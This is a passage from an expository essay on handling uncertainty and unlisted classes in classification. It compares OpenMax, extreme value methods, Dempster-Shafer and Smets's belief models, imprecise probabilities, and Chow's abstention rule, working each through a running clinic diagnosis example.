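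Suppose two patients each have scores of 4 for flu, 2 for a cold and 1 for pneumonia, and OpenMax adjusts only the top score. The first patient's distance from the average flu case has a 0.05 probability of being abnormal, so OpenMax moves 0.2 of the flu score to "unknown", leaving 3.8 for flu. For the second patient the probability is 0.9, so OpenMax moves 3.6 to "unknown", leaving 0.4 for flu.

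| | Softmax, both patients | OpenMax, first patient | OpenMax, second patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Cold | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Pneumonia | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Unknown | none | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The 0.76 is enough to trigger a rejection, but it depends on the size of flu's score, and the calculation doesn't account for how common new diseases are. It is therefore not an estimate of how often such patients have an unlisted disease.

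### The Extreme Value Machine

OpenMax describes each class by a single average. The Extreme Value Machine of Rudd and colleagues uses individual training examples instead, so it can fit classes with irregular shapes. For each example, it takes half the distance to each of the nearest examples from other classes and fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. The probability that a new input belongs with that example is then

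Ψ = exp(−(d/λ)^κ)

where d is the distance between the two, and λ and κ are the fitted scale and shape. If λ is 4 and κ is 2, an input at distance 2 gets 0.78 and an input at distance 8 gets 0.02. Each class takes the highest value among its examples, and the classifier returns "unknown" if no class reaches a threshold δ. The values for different classes don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be low at once.

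The method saves memory by keeping only enough examples from each class to cover the rest of that class. Developers can also add a new class without retraining on all the data, which matters if a clinic expects to keep finding new diseases.

The threshold δ is hard to set because nobody has examples of the unknown classes to test it on. Rudd and colleagues leave some known classes out of training, treat them as unknown, and choose the δ that best balances accuracy against rejection. This assumes that real unknowns will differ from the known classes roughly as the known classes differ from each other.

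Vignotto and Engelke (2018) argue in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* that the whole method relies on a similar assumption. If diseases were placed along a line, with flu at 0, a cold at 100 and pneumonia at 104, flu's half-distances would be about 50, and the classifier would probably label a new disease at 30 as flu. A new disease at 134 is also 30 units from the nearest known disease, but the classifier would reject it because pneumonia's half-distance to a cold is only 2. The distance between flu and a cold gives no information about where unknown diseases lie.

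They also object that the Weibull fit assumes half-distances can be arbitrarily close to zero, which is false if two classes are perfectly separated. They add that users have no way to choose δ so that the method wrongly rejects a set share of known cases, such as 5%.

One of their own methods ignores the boundaries between known classes. It finds the k training examples nearest to the new input, divides each of their distances by the distance to the (k + 1)th nearest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the input lies among the training data and each input has p measurements, this average approaches −1/p as the data grow, so with two measurements it should be about −0.5. For example, distances of 1, 3 and 3.5, with the next example at 4, give −0.60. For an input 100 units further away, distances of 101, 103 and 103.5, with the next at 104, give −0.01. The classifier uses this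 average to test the hypothesis that the input came from a known class. With 1,000 measurements, however, the expected value for a known input is −0.001, so the average is likely to be much less useful for telling known inputs from distant ones.

Later work suggested that such specialised methods were less necessary than they had seemed. Sagar Vaze and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need?*, found that the better a network was at telling known classes apart, the better it tended to be at spotting unknown ones. With improved training, an ordinary classifier rivalled specialised methods on standard image benchmarks. It rejected inputs whose highest score was low, using raw scores, which keep the overall level that softmax discards.

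The finding is empirical and comes with no guarantee, since a raw-score threshold would still accept the distant patient, whose scores are 20, 10 and 0. But it makes OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine mainly of historical interest for image classification. A developer today should probably start with a well-trained classifier and a threshold on its raw scores, and add a more elaborate method only if that improves the results.

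### Can conflict reveal a missing answer?

All of these methods compare a new patient with earlier ones. A clinic that has only a nurse's note and a pharmacist's call can't make that comparison, but it can check whether the two sources contradict each other. Smets's transferable belief model treats such a contradiction as a possible sign that the frame is incomplete.

For the note and the call, Smets leaves the 0.20 of conflict on the empty set and doesn't rescale the other masses:

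| | Dempster | Smets |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| Cold | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Flu or cold | 0.225 | 0.18 |
| Whole frame | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Empty set | 0 | 0.20 |

The belief that the patient has one of the three diseases is now 0.8 instead of 1.

*The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013; first published in 1992) offers an explanation for the missing 0.2. People can list only the answers they can think of, and in doing so they implicitly rule out all others, perhaps wrongly. Any mass that would have gone to an answer they hadn't thought of ends up on the empty set. Smets traces his decision to stop rescaling to a conversation with Zadeh and Yager in 1980.

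Smets has two arguments against rescaling. The first is that plausibility is the most support an answer could receive, so learning a new fact should never raise it. In the nurse's note, a cold has a plausibility of 0.5. If a test then rules out flu, Dempster's rule raises this to 1, but without rescaling it stays at 0.5. Smets admits that this argument depends on his own definition of plausibility.

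The second argument is that, without rescaling, averaging and updating give the same result in either order. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two files describes a patient. One file gives flu 0.8 and a cold 0.2, and the other gives pneumonia 1. Averaging them gives flu 0.4, a cold 0.1 and pneumonia 0.5. A test then rules out flu. Without rescaling, a cold gets 0.1 whether we average or update first. With rescaling, it gets 0.17 if we average first and 0.5 if we update first.

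Smets thinks the order shouldn't matter. But ordinary conditional probability has the same mismatch, and a Bayesian would say that 0.17 is correct. Ruling out flu is evidence that the coin picked the second file. Updating each file separately ignores that evidence, so the argument gives a Bayesian no reason to stop rescaling.

Leaving out the division does have a practical advantage. *About Updating* (2013) notes that the unnormalised rule still works when a new fact contradicts everything the doctor believed. Dempster's rule would have to divide by zero in that case.

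### Unreliable sources or a missing answer?

In *Reasoning with Mass Distributions*, Kruse, Nauck and Klawonn (2013) object to Smets's interpretation of the empty set. They think of mass as coming from experts who each choose a set of answers. If new information completely contradicts an expert, they conclude that the expert was wrong and rescale the remaining mass so that the error doesn't weaken belief in what the other experts reported. They argue that under Smets's open-world assumption an expert can never be wrong, because any contradiction can count as a sign of a missing answer.

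Two simple cases support them. If the patient has whooping cough but the nurse and the pharmacist both report flu, the right answer is missing from the list, yet the reports don't conflict. If the patient does have flu, and ten sources each give flu 0.9 and a cold 0.1, all ten strongly favour the right disease. But without rescaling, their combined support for flu is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and about 0.65 goes to the empty set. This conflict comes from combining many small doubts, and more sources like these would increase it. Smets himself expects some contradiction as evidence accumulates, and he sets no limit above which it becomes unacceptable.

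His interpretation assumes that each report allows for answers that are not on the list. We can see this if we add a fourth entry, "unlisted", to the clinic's frame. If the nurse's "flu" means "flu or something unlisted" and the pharmacist's "cold" means "a cold or something unlisted", the only answer the two reports share is "unlisted", so the 0.20 of conflict becomes support for it. If the reports keep their literal meanings, the 0.20 is still conflict.

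Smets's interpretation is therefore reasonable when sources had to choose the nearest item on a list, as a nurse would with a drop-down menu of three diseases. It fits poorly when a laboratory has identified the flu virus, because if another source disagrees with the laboratory, one of them has probably made a mistake. High conflict is a good reason to investigate a case, but the investigator cannot tell from the conflict alone whether to replace a source or extend the list.

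### Saying what the answer is not

*Open World Dempster-Shafer Using Complementary Sets* (Skau, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) separates the two explanations by letting sources report exclusions. A source can put mass on {flu, cold} and also on "anything except flu or a cold", which includes pneumonia and every disease nobody has listed. Combining two ordinary sets gives their overlap, as before. Combining an ordinary set with an exclusion removes the excluded answers from the set, and combining two exclusions rules out every answer that either one excludes.

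In one of their examples, with our three diseases in place of their letters, the first source gives 0.1 to {flu, cold} and the second gives 0.3 to pneumonia. These contradict each other, so their product, 0.03, counts as conflict. The first source also gives 0.4 to "not flu", and the second gives 0.1 to "neither a cold nor pneumonia". Both can be right if the patient has none of the three diseases, so their product, 0.04, goes to "none of these". Smets's model would put both amounts, 0.07 in total, on the empty set.

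Skau and colleagues tested the method on the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements with 50 flowers from each of three species. They trained a separate detector on 30 flowers of each species, which could answer only "this species" or "not this species", and kept the other 20 for testing. With only the versicolor and virginica detectors in use, the results were:

| True species | Correct | Wrong species | Neither detector accepted it | Both detectors accepted it |
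|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setosa (unlisted) | not possible | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Versicolor | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Virginica | 18 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The method marked all 20 flowers of the unlisted species, setosa, as "neither". When the researchers added a setosa detector, those 20 moved to the right label and the other masses did not need recalculating. However, three flowers of the listed species had also been marked "neither", and they kept that label. A "neither" result can therefore also mean that a detector is too strict. Setosa is also an easy test, because its measurements differ clearly from those of the other two species.

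Their second test used a satellite image of Anchorage, Alaska, taken in August 2021. For each pixel, they calculated the index (X₁ − X₂)/(X₁ + X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the light reflected in two colour bands. Different pairs of bands indicate water, vegetation or snow. For vegetation, for example, an index below 0.2 put all of the pixel's mass on "not vegetation", and an index above 0.5 put it all on "vegetation". A pixel at 0.35, halfway between the thresholds, had a mass of 0.5 on each.

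When the list contained only water and vegetation, the method assigned high mass to "neither" across much of the image. Adding an index for snow or water moved some of this mass to snow and barely changed the mass on water and vegetation. A good deal of mass remained on "none of these", and the photograph suggested that the list also needed urban areas, rocks and minerals. The researchers judged these results by eye and gave no accuracy figure, so the test is more an illustration of the method than evidence of its accuracy.

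The exclusions also have to be justified. When a detector fails to recognise a flower, the method gives full mass to "not this species". Skau and colleagues acknowledge that this requires training data covering the whole species. If the training data might be unrepresentative, the detector's failure to recognise the flower should be treated as no information.

The same issue affects their answer to Zadeh. In slides for a 2023 talk, Skau and colleagues use a version of his example in which one doctor favours meningitis, the other favours a tumour, and each allows a small chance of concussion. They restate both opinions as exclusions. The first doctor gives 0.99 to "neither concussion nor a tumour" and 0.01 to "not a tumour", and the second does the same with meningitis in place of the tumour. Combining the two opinions produces no conflict and puts 0.9999 on a disease outside the list.

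This answer is sensible if the doctors reached their opinions by elimination, but strange if the first doctor found meningitis bacteria in the patient's spinal fluid. Recording that doctor's opinion only as an exclusion of two diseases leaves out the positive evidence, and the patient could be diagnosed with "something else" because two doctors disagreed. The method can distinguish conflict from a missing answer only if sources report evidence for one disease separately from evidence against the others.

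### Adding an "other" category

A simpler option is to add "other" to the list as a catch-all hypothesis, but Fioretti rejects this as illusory. He prefers to leave clues that don't fit as unexplained conflict, and suggests that people start looking for new hypotheses once the conflict passes some threshold. Estimates of this threshold exist only for particular experiments. He expects it to vary between people, with Sherlock Holmes's much lower than Dr Watson's.

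He also quotes Shafer's account of how people choose a frame. A narrow frame lets separate clues combine into an interesting conclusion but increases conflict, and a wider frame does the opposite. On this view, an investigator should keep revising the list until the evidence supports something specific without much contradiction.

Skau and colleagues object to a single wildcard entry for different reasons. It gives no systematic way to move support to a new disease once someone names it, and it cannot distinguish one missing disease from several. With their exclusions, "not flu" automatically includes whooping cough once it is on the list.

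Fioretti seems to worry more about how people behave than about the mathematics. A careless investigator can ignore 0.2 on the empty set as easily as 0.2 on "other". If a clinic orders further tests whenever "other" passes a threshold, it is using that category the way he wants people to use conflict.

Choosing the probabilities is harder. A clinic with records can use the Good-Turing estimate, which was 0.12 for the sample of 100 patients, instead of the arbitrary 1/4 that indifference assigns to "other". This estimates how common unlisted diseases are, but Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the patient's symptoms if the disease is unlisted, and nobody knows what symptoms an unnamed disease causes.

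Consider again the whooping-cough patient, with likelihoods of 2%, 1% and 1% for the listed diseases, and the second patient, with 80%, 40% and 40%. Give "other" a starting probability of 0.12 and share the rest equally among the listed diseases. The final probability of "other" is then:

| Assumed chance of these symptoms in an unlisted disease | Whooping-cough patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
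| 1% | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In every row, "other" is much more probable for the whooping-cough patient, so adding the category restores the warning that rescaling had removed. But the probability ranges from 0.09 to 0.84 depending on a number the clinic has to guess. The clinic could use this probability to rank patients for further tests, but should not read it as the chance that a patient has an unlisted disease.

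A belief function avoids that guess by leaving mass uncommitted. If the 0.2 from the nurse's misfiled note goes to the extended list as a whole, "other" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2. But anyone who has to bet must guess again. The practitioners' guide *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a weather forecast that gives 0.4 to rain and 0.6 to "anything but snow". If the list is rain, snow and hail, rain and hail share the 0.6 equally, so rain has a pignistic (betting) probability of 0.7. Adding ice pellets to the list lowers it to 0.6, with the same forecast. With no fixed list, "anything but snow" has no definite number of members, so there is no single correct way to divide its mass.

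## Can ordinary probability do the same work?

Many Bayesians think nobody needs belief functions or possibility theory, because ordinary probability, used properly, can express the same ignorance. Dubois and Prade quote Cheeseman's view that the newer theories are "at best unnecessary, and at worst misleading". The two sides are mathematically closer than Cheeseman implies, since a suitable set of probability distributions can reproduce the numbers in any of these theories.

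### How the theories fit together

Probability distributions and necessity measures are both special cases of belief functions. Every belief function is a coherent lower probability, which gives each set of answers the smallest probability it has under any distribution in a collection called a credal set. For the nurse's note, the credal set contains every distribution that gives flu at least 0.5 and pneumonia at most 0.2.

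| Representation | What it allows | Special case of |
|---|---|---|
| Probability distribution | mass on single answers only | belief function |
| Necessity measure | mass on nested sets only | belief function |
| Belief function | mass on any non-empty sets | coherent lower probability |
| Coherent lower probability | a lower bound for every set, each reached by some distribution | credal set |

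Some simple opinions fit only the last row. *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (Walley, 1996) describes a football fan who thinks that the home team will probably not win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. The distributions consistent with these opinions are the mixtures of three extreme ones, which are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) in the order win, draw, loss. The lowest probabilities are therefore 1/3 for a win, 1/4 for a draw and 0 for a loss. For the pairs, they are 2/3 for a win or draw, 1/2 for a win or loss and 1/2 for a draw or loss. Möbius inversion gives the whole frame a mass of 1 − (2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) + (1/3 + 1/4 + 0) = −1/12. Because this mass is negative, the lowest probabilities do not form a belief function.

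Even the lower probabilities don't capture everything the fan thinks. They allow a distribution of 1/3 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 1/6 for a loss, although he thinks a win is more probable than a draw. Walley therefore prefers to use prices for all bets, including those that pay different amounts for different results. These prices contain the same information as a closed, convex credal set.

### Is a belief function really a set of probabilities?

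Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin argued in 1992 that people use belief functions for two different jobs, putting bounds on partly known probabilities and representing evidence. In their view, Dempster's rule is suitable for combining evidence but gives wrong answers when belief functions are used as bounds on probabilities.

Suppose a clinic's records show that 60% of patients have flu and 40% have either a cold or pneumonia, without specifying which. The masses are 0.6 on flu and 0.4 on {cold, pneumonia}. A test then rules out pneumonia for one patient. The probability that this patient has flu is 1 if the 40% all had pneumonia and 0.6 if they all had colds, so the records only place it between 0.6 and 1. Dempster's rule moves the 0.4 to a cold and gives flu exactly 0.6, as though the clinic had learned that none of its earlier patients had pneumonia.

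Smets accepts the result and defends it with an example. A machine has one broken circuit. Circuits from factory A are green, and circuits from factory B are white or pink. A sensor reports that the broken circuit is not pink. Smets thinks this is no reason to change your belief that the circuit came from factory A, because nobody drew it at random from a population with a known share of pink circuits. He complains that treating belief functions as bounds on a hidden probability has "poisoned" the literature. In his theory, the set of compatible distributions is a by-product, consisting of the betting probabilities a person would use on different betting frames.

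For the clinic's records, Halpern and Fagin seem to be right. The patients are a population, some unknown share of them had pneumonia, and ruling out pneumonia can only make flu more probable. Smets has a better case when the mass comes from the possible meanings of a report. But Walley points out that even in that case, Dempster's rule still requires assuming that the new fact doesn't change the relative chances of the different meanings.

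Like Denœux, Pearl reads the belief in flu as the probability that the evidence proves flu. He objects that a doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to have flu.

Smets calls Pearl's reading a nice interpretation but shows that it can lead to a different updating rule from Dempster's. If the doctor learns that the note itself proves "flu or cold", she can exclude the chance that it was misfiled, and the belief in flu rises to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If she instead learns from a separate test that the patient does not have pneumonia, the note may still have been misfiled, so Dempster's rule leaves the belief in flu at 0.5. To get Dempster's rule from Pearl's reading, we have to add the test result as a premise and ask again what the evidence proves.

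Shafer would reject the demand that a doctor always give a probability of flu. He found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He also admired the nineteenth-century writer Augustin Cournot, who held that some propositions may have no numerical probability. If flu has no numerical probability for this patient, the doctor can still report how strongly her evidence supports it. But she also has to choose a treatment, and a Bayesian will say that her choice depends on how likely flu is.

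### Putting a probability on the probability

The Bayesian's best reply to the puzzle of the clinics is to use a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities. Saffiotti reports in *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty* that defenders of Bayesian methods usually follow the statistician Dennis Lindley, who called this "extending the conversation". Someone may think that a probability is exactly 60%, about 60%, or between 40% and 80%. If we represent each opinion with a single number, all three become 0.6. A second-order distribution treats the probability itself as unknown, so each opinion gets a different distribution.

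The usual choice for a coin's chance of heads is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b). After h heads and t tails it becomes Beta(a + h, b + t), so a and b work like counts of earlier heads and tails. Beta(1, 1) is flat, meaning every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely, while Beta(100, 100) is concentrated near 1/2.

| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the first toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
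| Standard deviation of the chance of heads | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| Probability of heads after 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.667 | 0.510 |
| Probability that the first two tosses are both heads | 0.333 | 0.251 |

The Dirichlet distribution does the same for three or more answers, and some neural networks now output one. Suppose both clinics start with a flat Dirichlet distribution over flu, cold and pneumonia, and each then sees ten new patients, seven with flu. At the clinic with no records, the probability of flu rises from 1/3 to 8/13, or 0.62. At the clinic with 30,000 records, it stays at 0.33. A manager who can see the whole second-order distribution can tell whether more records would help.

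I think this fully answers the narrow complaint that probability gives both clinics the same output. The complaint is correct only about a program that reports the average and discards the rest. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, repeat the argument that a single distribution cannot distinguish indifference from ignorance, but they also list higher-order probabilities among the alternatives to classical probability. By that classification, a Bayesian with a second-order distribution is already using one of the alternatives.

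A second-order distribution over three diseases gives no probability to a fourth, so it can't account for the patient with whooping cough. To include her case, a Bayesian needs a prior such as the Pitman-Yor process, which allows new types.

### Must degrees of belief be probabilities?

Some Bayesians make the stronger claim that any reasonable degrees of belief must be probabilities. Cheeseman supported this claim with a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Possibility theory can meet Cox's first requirement, which concerns the credibility of "A and B". His second requirement is that the credibility of "not A" depends only on the credibility of A.

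Cox showed that, under some technical conditions, any measure meeting both requirements is a probability, perhaps on a different scale. Dubois and Prade had objected to his condition about second derivatives, but they note that a weaker and more natural condition is enough, namely that the functions are continuous and strictly increasing or decreasing.

Their main objection is to the second requirement. In the nurse's note, a cold and pneumonia each have a belief of 0, but the belief that the patient does not have a cold is 0.5 and the belief that she does not have pneumonia is 0.8. No function can turn 0 into both 0.5 and 0.8, so Cox's requirement excludes belief functions from the start. His theorem is therefore a good reason to use probability only for someone who already accepts one number per proposition.

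The Dutch-book argument, which goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, is based on betting. In Cuzzolin's account, you name one price for a bet, and an opponent then decides whether you buy or sell and how large the bet is. Suppose a doctor's prices are 0.5 for a bet that pays 1 if the patient has flu, 0.3 for a cold, and 0.9 for "flu or cold". The opponent sells her the "flu or cold" bet for 0.9 and buys the other two from her for 0.8 in total. Whatever the patient has, the payments on the bets cancel, and the doctor loses 0.1. Only prices that obey the rules of probability avoid every such guaranteed loss.

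Martin's reply, that people can have separate buying and selling prices, also applies here. Using the nurse's note, the doctor would pay up to 0.8 for "flu or cold", but she would not sell flu for less than 1 or a cold for less than 0.5. An opponent who sold her the pair for 0.8 would then have to pay 1.5 to buy the two bets back separately. Walley calls the demand for a single price the "Bayesian dogma of precision" and finds none of the arguments for it compelling.

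Walley's theory allows separate buying and selling prices for a bet, but the highest price a person would pay must meet three conditions. It must be no lower than the least the bet can return. It must double when the stakes double. For two bets together, it must be at least the sum of the highest prices for each. Walley measures the stakes in units of utility, because people may not treat large sums of money like small ones. If buying and selling prices always coincide, these conditions give ordinary probability.

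With two prices, you may be unable to choose. Walley's theory permits you to buy, sell or do nothing at any price between them. Smets avoids this by accepting de Finetti's conclusion for bets but not for beliefs. In his model, people hold beliefs as belief functions and convert them to pignistic probabilities when they have to act. To justify sharing mass equally in the conversion, he imagines that you must buy one drink for whichever of two friends wins a coin toss. Averaging your beliefs about their tastes and then converting should give the same result as converting first and then averaging. Together with two uncontroversial conditions, this requirement makes equal sharing the only possible method.

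But the betting probabilities depend on the frame. Smets describes a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one alarm means circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the other means circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard's betting probabilities are 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. He then reads that C1 occurs exactly when D1 does. Smets sees no need to change the numbers, since the guard's belief in each state is 0 and only the betting frames differ. However, an opponent could sell the guard a bet on C1 for 1/2, buy one on D1 from him for 1/3, and keep the 1/6 difference. Smets can prevent this by using one frame for all the bets on offer, but then the price of a bet on C1 depends on which other bets are available, so the old problem with the principle of indifference now affects decisions instead of beliefs.

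### What a flat prior commits you to

A Bayesian who expresses ignorance with a flat prior has the same problem with lists and scales. Under Beta(1, 1), the probability of two heads in two tosses is the average of p² over all values of p from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. Someone who claims to know nothing about a coin has therefore agreed to bet on two heads at odds of 2 to 1 against. If she had instead put the flat prior on p², the chance of two heads, the probability of two heads would be 1/2, and the probability of heads on the first toss would be 2/3.

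Walley makes a similar complaint about Cheeseman's treatment of the sentence "Mary is probably young". Cheeseman represented "probably" with a second-order distribution and then replaced the distribution with its mean, 0.9. Someone told only that a thing is probable would then be willing to bet $9 to win $1 on it. Walley takes "probably" to mean only that the probability is at least 1/2.

Bayesians can answer that such commitments matter little once there are enough data, which is usually true. With few data, they can try several priors and see how much the answer changes. Walley made this precaution a method in another 1996 paper, about drawing marbles from a bag.

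### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

Instead of choosing one Dirichlet prior, the imprecise Dirichlet model uses all those with the same total weight s. The weight works like a number of imaginary earlier observations, and the priors differ in how they divide these among the answers. If an answer has turned up n times in N observations, its probability under the different priors runs from

n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s)

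The lower end comes from priors that give the answer almost none of the imaginary observations, and the upper end from priors that give it almost all of them. With s = 2, seven flu cases in ten patients give flu a probability between 7/12 (0.583) and 9/12 (0.75). With no data, the interval is [0, 1]. For the clinic with 30,000 records, it runs from 0.33331 to 0.33338.

Splitting pneumonia into two kinds does not affect these intervals, but it lowers the probability of flu under a flat Dirichlet prior. If seven of ten patients have flu, that probability is 8/13 with three diseases on the list and 8/14 with four.

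The model also produces a belief function. If the other three patients had colds, the masses are 7/12 on flu, 3/12 on a cold and 2/12 on the whole frame, the same as if we had discounted the observed frequencies by s/(N + s). A statistician can therefore get a belief function by ordinary Bayesian updating if she starts with more than one prior.

The interval from Walley's model bounds the probability that the next patient has flu, but it does not measure how far the true frequency of flu might be from 7 in 10. If we count patients as either flu or not flu, a flat prior with the same data gives a 95% range of about 0.39 to 0.89 for that frequency. A narrow interval from Walley's model means only that the choice of prior has little effect.

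Someone also has to choose s. Walley suggested 1 or 2, and with s = 1 the interval for flu shrinks to [0.636, 0.727]. The choice can matter a lot for new diseases. For the clinic whose 100 records included 12 singletons, the model with s = 2 gives an unseen disease a probability of at most 2/102, or about 0.02, whereas the Good-Turing estimate was 0.12. Like the Dirichlet process, the model uses the number of records and ignores how varied they are.

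### Too ignorant to learn

The clinic could never learn anything if it included every possible prior, and not only those with a weight of 2, even though doing so may seem more honest. Suppose one prior starts with a 1% chance of flu and has the weight of a million patients. After seven flu cases in ten, its probability of flu has risen from 0.01 to only 0.010007. An equally heavy prior at 99% also barely moves. However many records arrive, the full set still contains priors heavy enough to be almost unaffected by them, so the interval for flu stays at practically [0, 1].

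Walley's model can learn because s limits how much weight a prior can have against the data. Its starting interval of [0, 1] expresses ignorance about the next patient but not about everything, since the choice of s already assumes how quickly to trust the data.

Updating can also destroy information. In one of Walley's examples, the statement that Mary is young gives every age up to 15 a possibility of 1. The possibility then falls in a straight line to 0 at age 40, so age 35 has a possibility of 0.2. Suppose we then learn that Mary is at least 5. If we treat the possibilities as upper probabilities and update every compatible distribution, all ages from 5 to 40 become fully possible. Age 35 does so because one compatible distribution gives 0.9 to age 3 and 0.1 to age 35, and ruling out age 3 raises the probability of age 35 to 1.

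Dempster's rule keeps the possibility of age 35 at 0.2, which Walley concedes is arguably more reasonable. His own remedy is to start with a more precise model that gives a positive lower probability to Mary being at least 5.

### When evidence makes the interval wider

Observing a result can also turn an exact probability into a wide interval, whatever the result is. Statisticians call this dilation. Walley gives a mathematical example, restated here with a machine that prints a number from 1 to 10,000. The machine works with probability 0.99, in which case every number is equally likely. It is faulty with probability 0.01, and then nobody knows how likely each number is.

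Suppose the machine prints 4,217. The probability that it is working and prints that number is 0.99/10,000, or 0.000099. If faulty machines always print 4,217, the probability that this one is working falls to 0.000099/(0.000099 + 0.01), or about 0.0098. If they always print some other number, this one must be working. The updated interval for the probability that it is working is therefore [0.0098, 1], and it would be the same whatever number the machine printed.

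| Method | Probability of a working machine before the number | After any number |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, faulty machines choose numbers evenly | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| Updating every distribution in the credal set | 0.99 | 0.0098 to 1 |

Dempster's rule does worst here. Someone using it would pay almost 0.99 for a bet that the machine is working, then sell the bet back for about 0.01 after seeing any number. This happens because the rule treats the 0.01 for faulty machines as though all of it had been assigned to the number that came up.

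The user of a credal set cannot lose money for certain this way, because she would not sell the bet for less than 1. But she may have a reason to avoid looking at the number. Suppose she must choose between the bet and a guaranteed payment of 0.5, and she always picks the option with the better worst case. Before looking she takes the bet, and after looking she takes the payment. This is a disadvantage of using sets, because Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing.

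Walley answers that the wide interval is correct. If we know nothing about how faulty machines behave, 4,217 could be strong evidence of a fault or could rule one out. The Bayesian keeps 0.99 only by assuming that a faulty machine is equally likely to produce any number. I think Walley is right about what the evidence supports. But most people would keep using the machine, which suggests that they too make some assumption about how faulty machines behave.

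### How do you score an interval?

The Brier score is one way to compare forecasters who give ordinary probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. It is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her real opinion. If she thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 gives 0.25.

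In 2012, Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no score consisting of a single real number is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. We can see the difficulty by trying to add the forecast [0, 1] to the Brier score. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not it rains. Suppose we also give [0, 1] a fixed score:

- If it is below 0.25, a forecaster who really thinks the chance is 0.5 does better by claiming to know nothing.
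- If it is above 0.25, a forecaster who knows nothing does better by stating 0.5.
- If it is exactly 0.25, neither of them has any reason to be honest about which she is.

Giving the forecast [0, 1] different scores for rain and for no rain does not help. Either some forecaster with a precise opinion would prefer to state [0, 1], or some precise forecast scores at least as well whether or not it rains. Seidenfeld and colleagues found a strictly proper method that uses several scores in order, with later ones breaking ties, but it also requires an assumption about how forecasters choose when their probabilities are imprecise.

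Developers train and compare machine-learning models by minimising a single number. This gives ordinary probability a practical advantage, because rewarding good forecasts is not enough to get honest intervals from a model. A developer who wants intervals can instead train a model to give ordinary probabilities, repeat the analysis with several priors, and report the range when the answers differ.

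## When should a system decline to answer?

A clinic may know only that the probability of flu lies between 0.58 and 0.75. To decide whether to tell the patient that she has flu, it also needs a rule for choosing among its options and a value for abstention, which means withholding an answer or giving several instead of one. This is true whether the clinic represents its uncertainty with an interval, a mass function or a possibility distribution.

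Unless stated otherwise, a correct diagnosis in the examples below is worth 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.6. This means the clinic values abstaining as much as a diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right. A clinic with a cheap follow-up test might set the value of abstaining higher. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" sets it at 0, so a system never gains by abstaining.

### Chow's rule

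The engineer C. K. Chow solved the problem for ordinary probabilities in 1957, while studying machines that read printed characters. With the values above, the expected value of naming a disease is its probability, so the clinic should name the most probable disease if its probability is above 0.6 and abstain otherwise.

Suppose the most probable disease has a probability of 0.95 for 50 patients, 0.7 for another 30 and 0.5 for the last 20.

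| Threshold | Patients declined | Error rate among the rest | Average value per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 21.5% | 0.785 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 14.4% | 0.805 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5% | 0.775 |

A threshold of 0.8 gives the lowest error rate, but it leaves the clinic worse off than if it had answered everyone, because the clinic turns away 30 patients it would have diagnosed correctly 70% of the time. Chow showed in 1970 that if the probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors than a threshold rule while declining the same share of cases.

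Real classifiers often don't meet that condition, and Chow's rule would have accepted EfficientNet's confident mistakes. The rule also can't distinguish a measured split between classes from unknown odds.

### Turning masses into betting odds

Smets kept belief functions for holding beliefs and pignistic probabilities, named after the Latin *pignus*, a bet, for acting on them. As a formula, his equal sharing of each focal set's mass is:

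BetP(x) = the sum of m(A)/|A| over every focal set A that contains x

In the nurse's note, flu has a mass of 0.5, {flu, cold} has 0.3 and the whole three-element frame has 0.2, so flu's pignistic probability is 0.5 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.717. This is above the 0.6 threshold, so the clinic names flu.

One objection is that this step discards the ignorance the belief function recorded. The clinic with no records gets pignistic probabilities of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the clinic that measured an even split. If abstaining were worth only 0.3, both clinics would name a disease.

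Smets can answer that the doctor converts her beliefs into probabilities only for the decision at hand and keeps the belief function for later. Suppose the pharmacist phones both clinics to report a cold, with a mass of 0.4 on a cold and 0.6 on the frame. After Dempster's rule, the pignistic probability of a cold is 0.6 at the clinic with no records and 0.45 at the other. A clinic's ignorance therefore affects how much the call changes its probabilities. But making a system decline today because it has no evidence requires a different rule.

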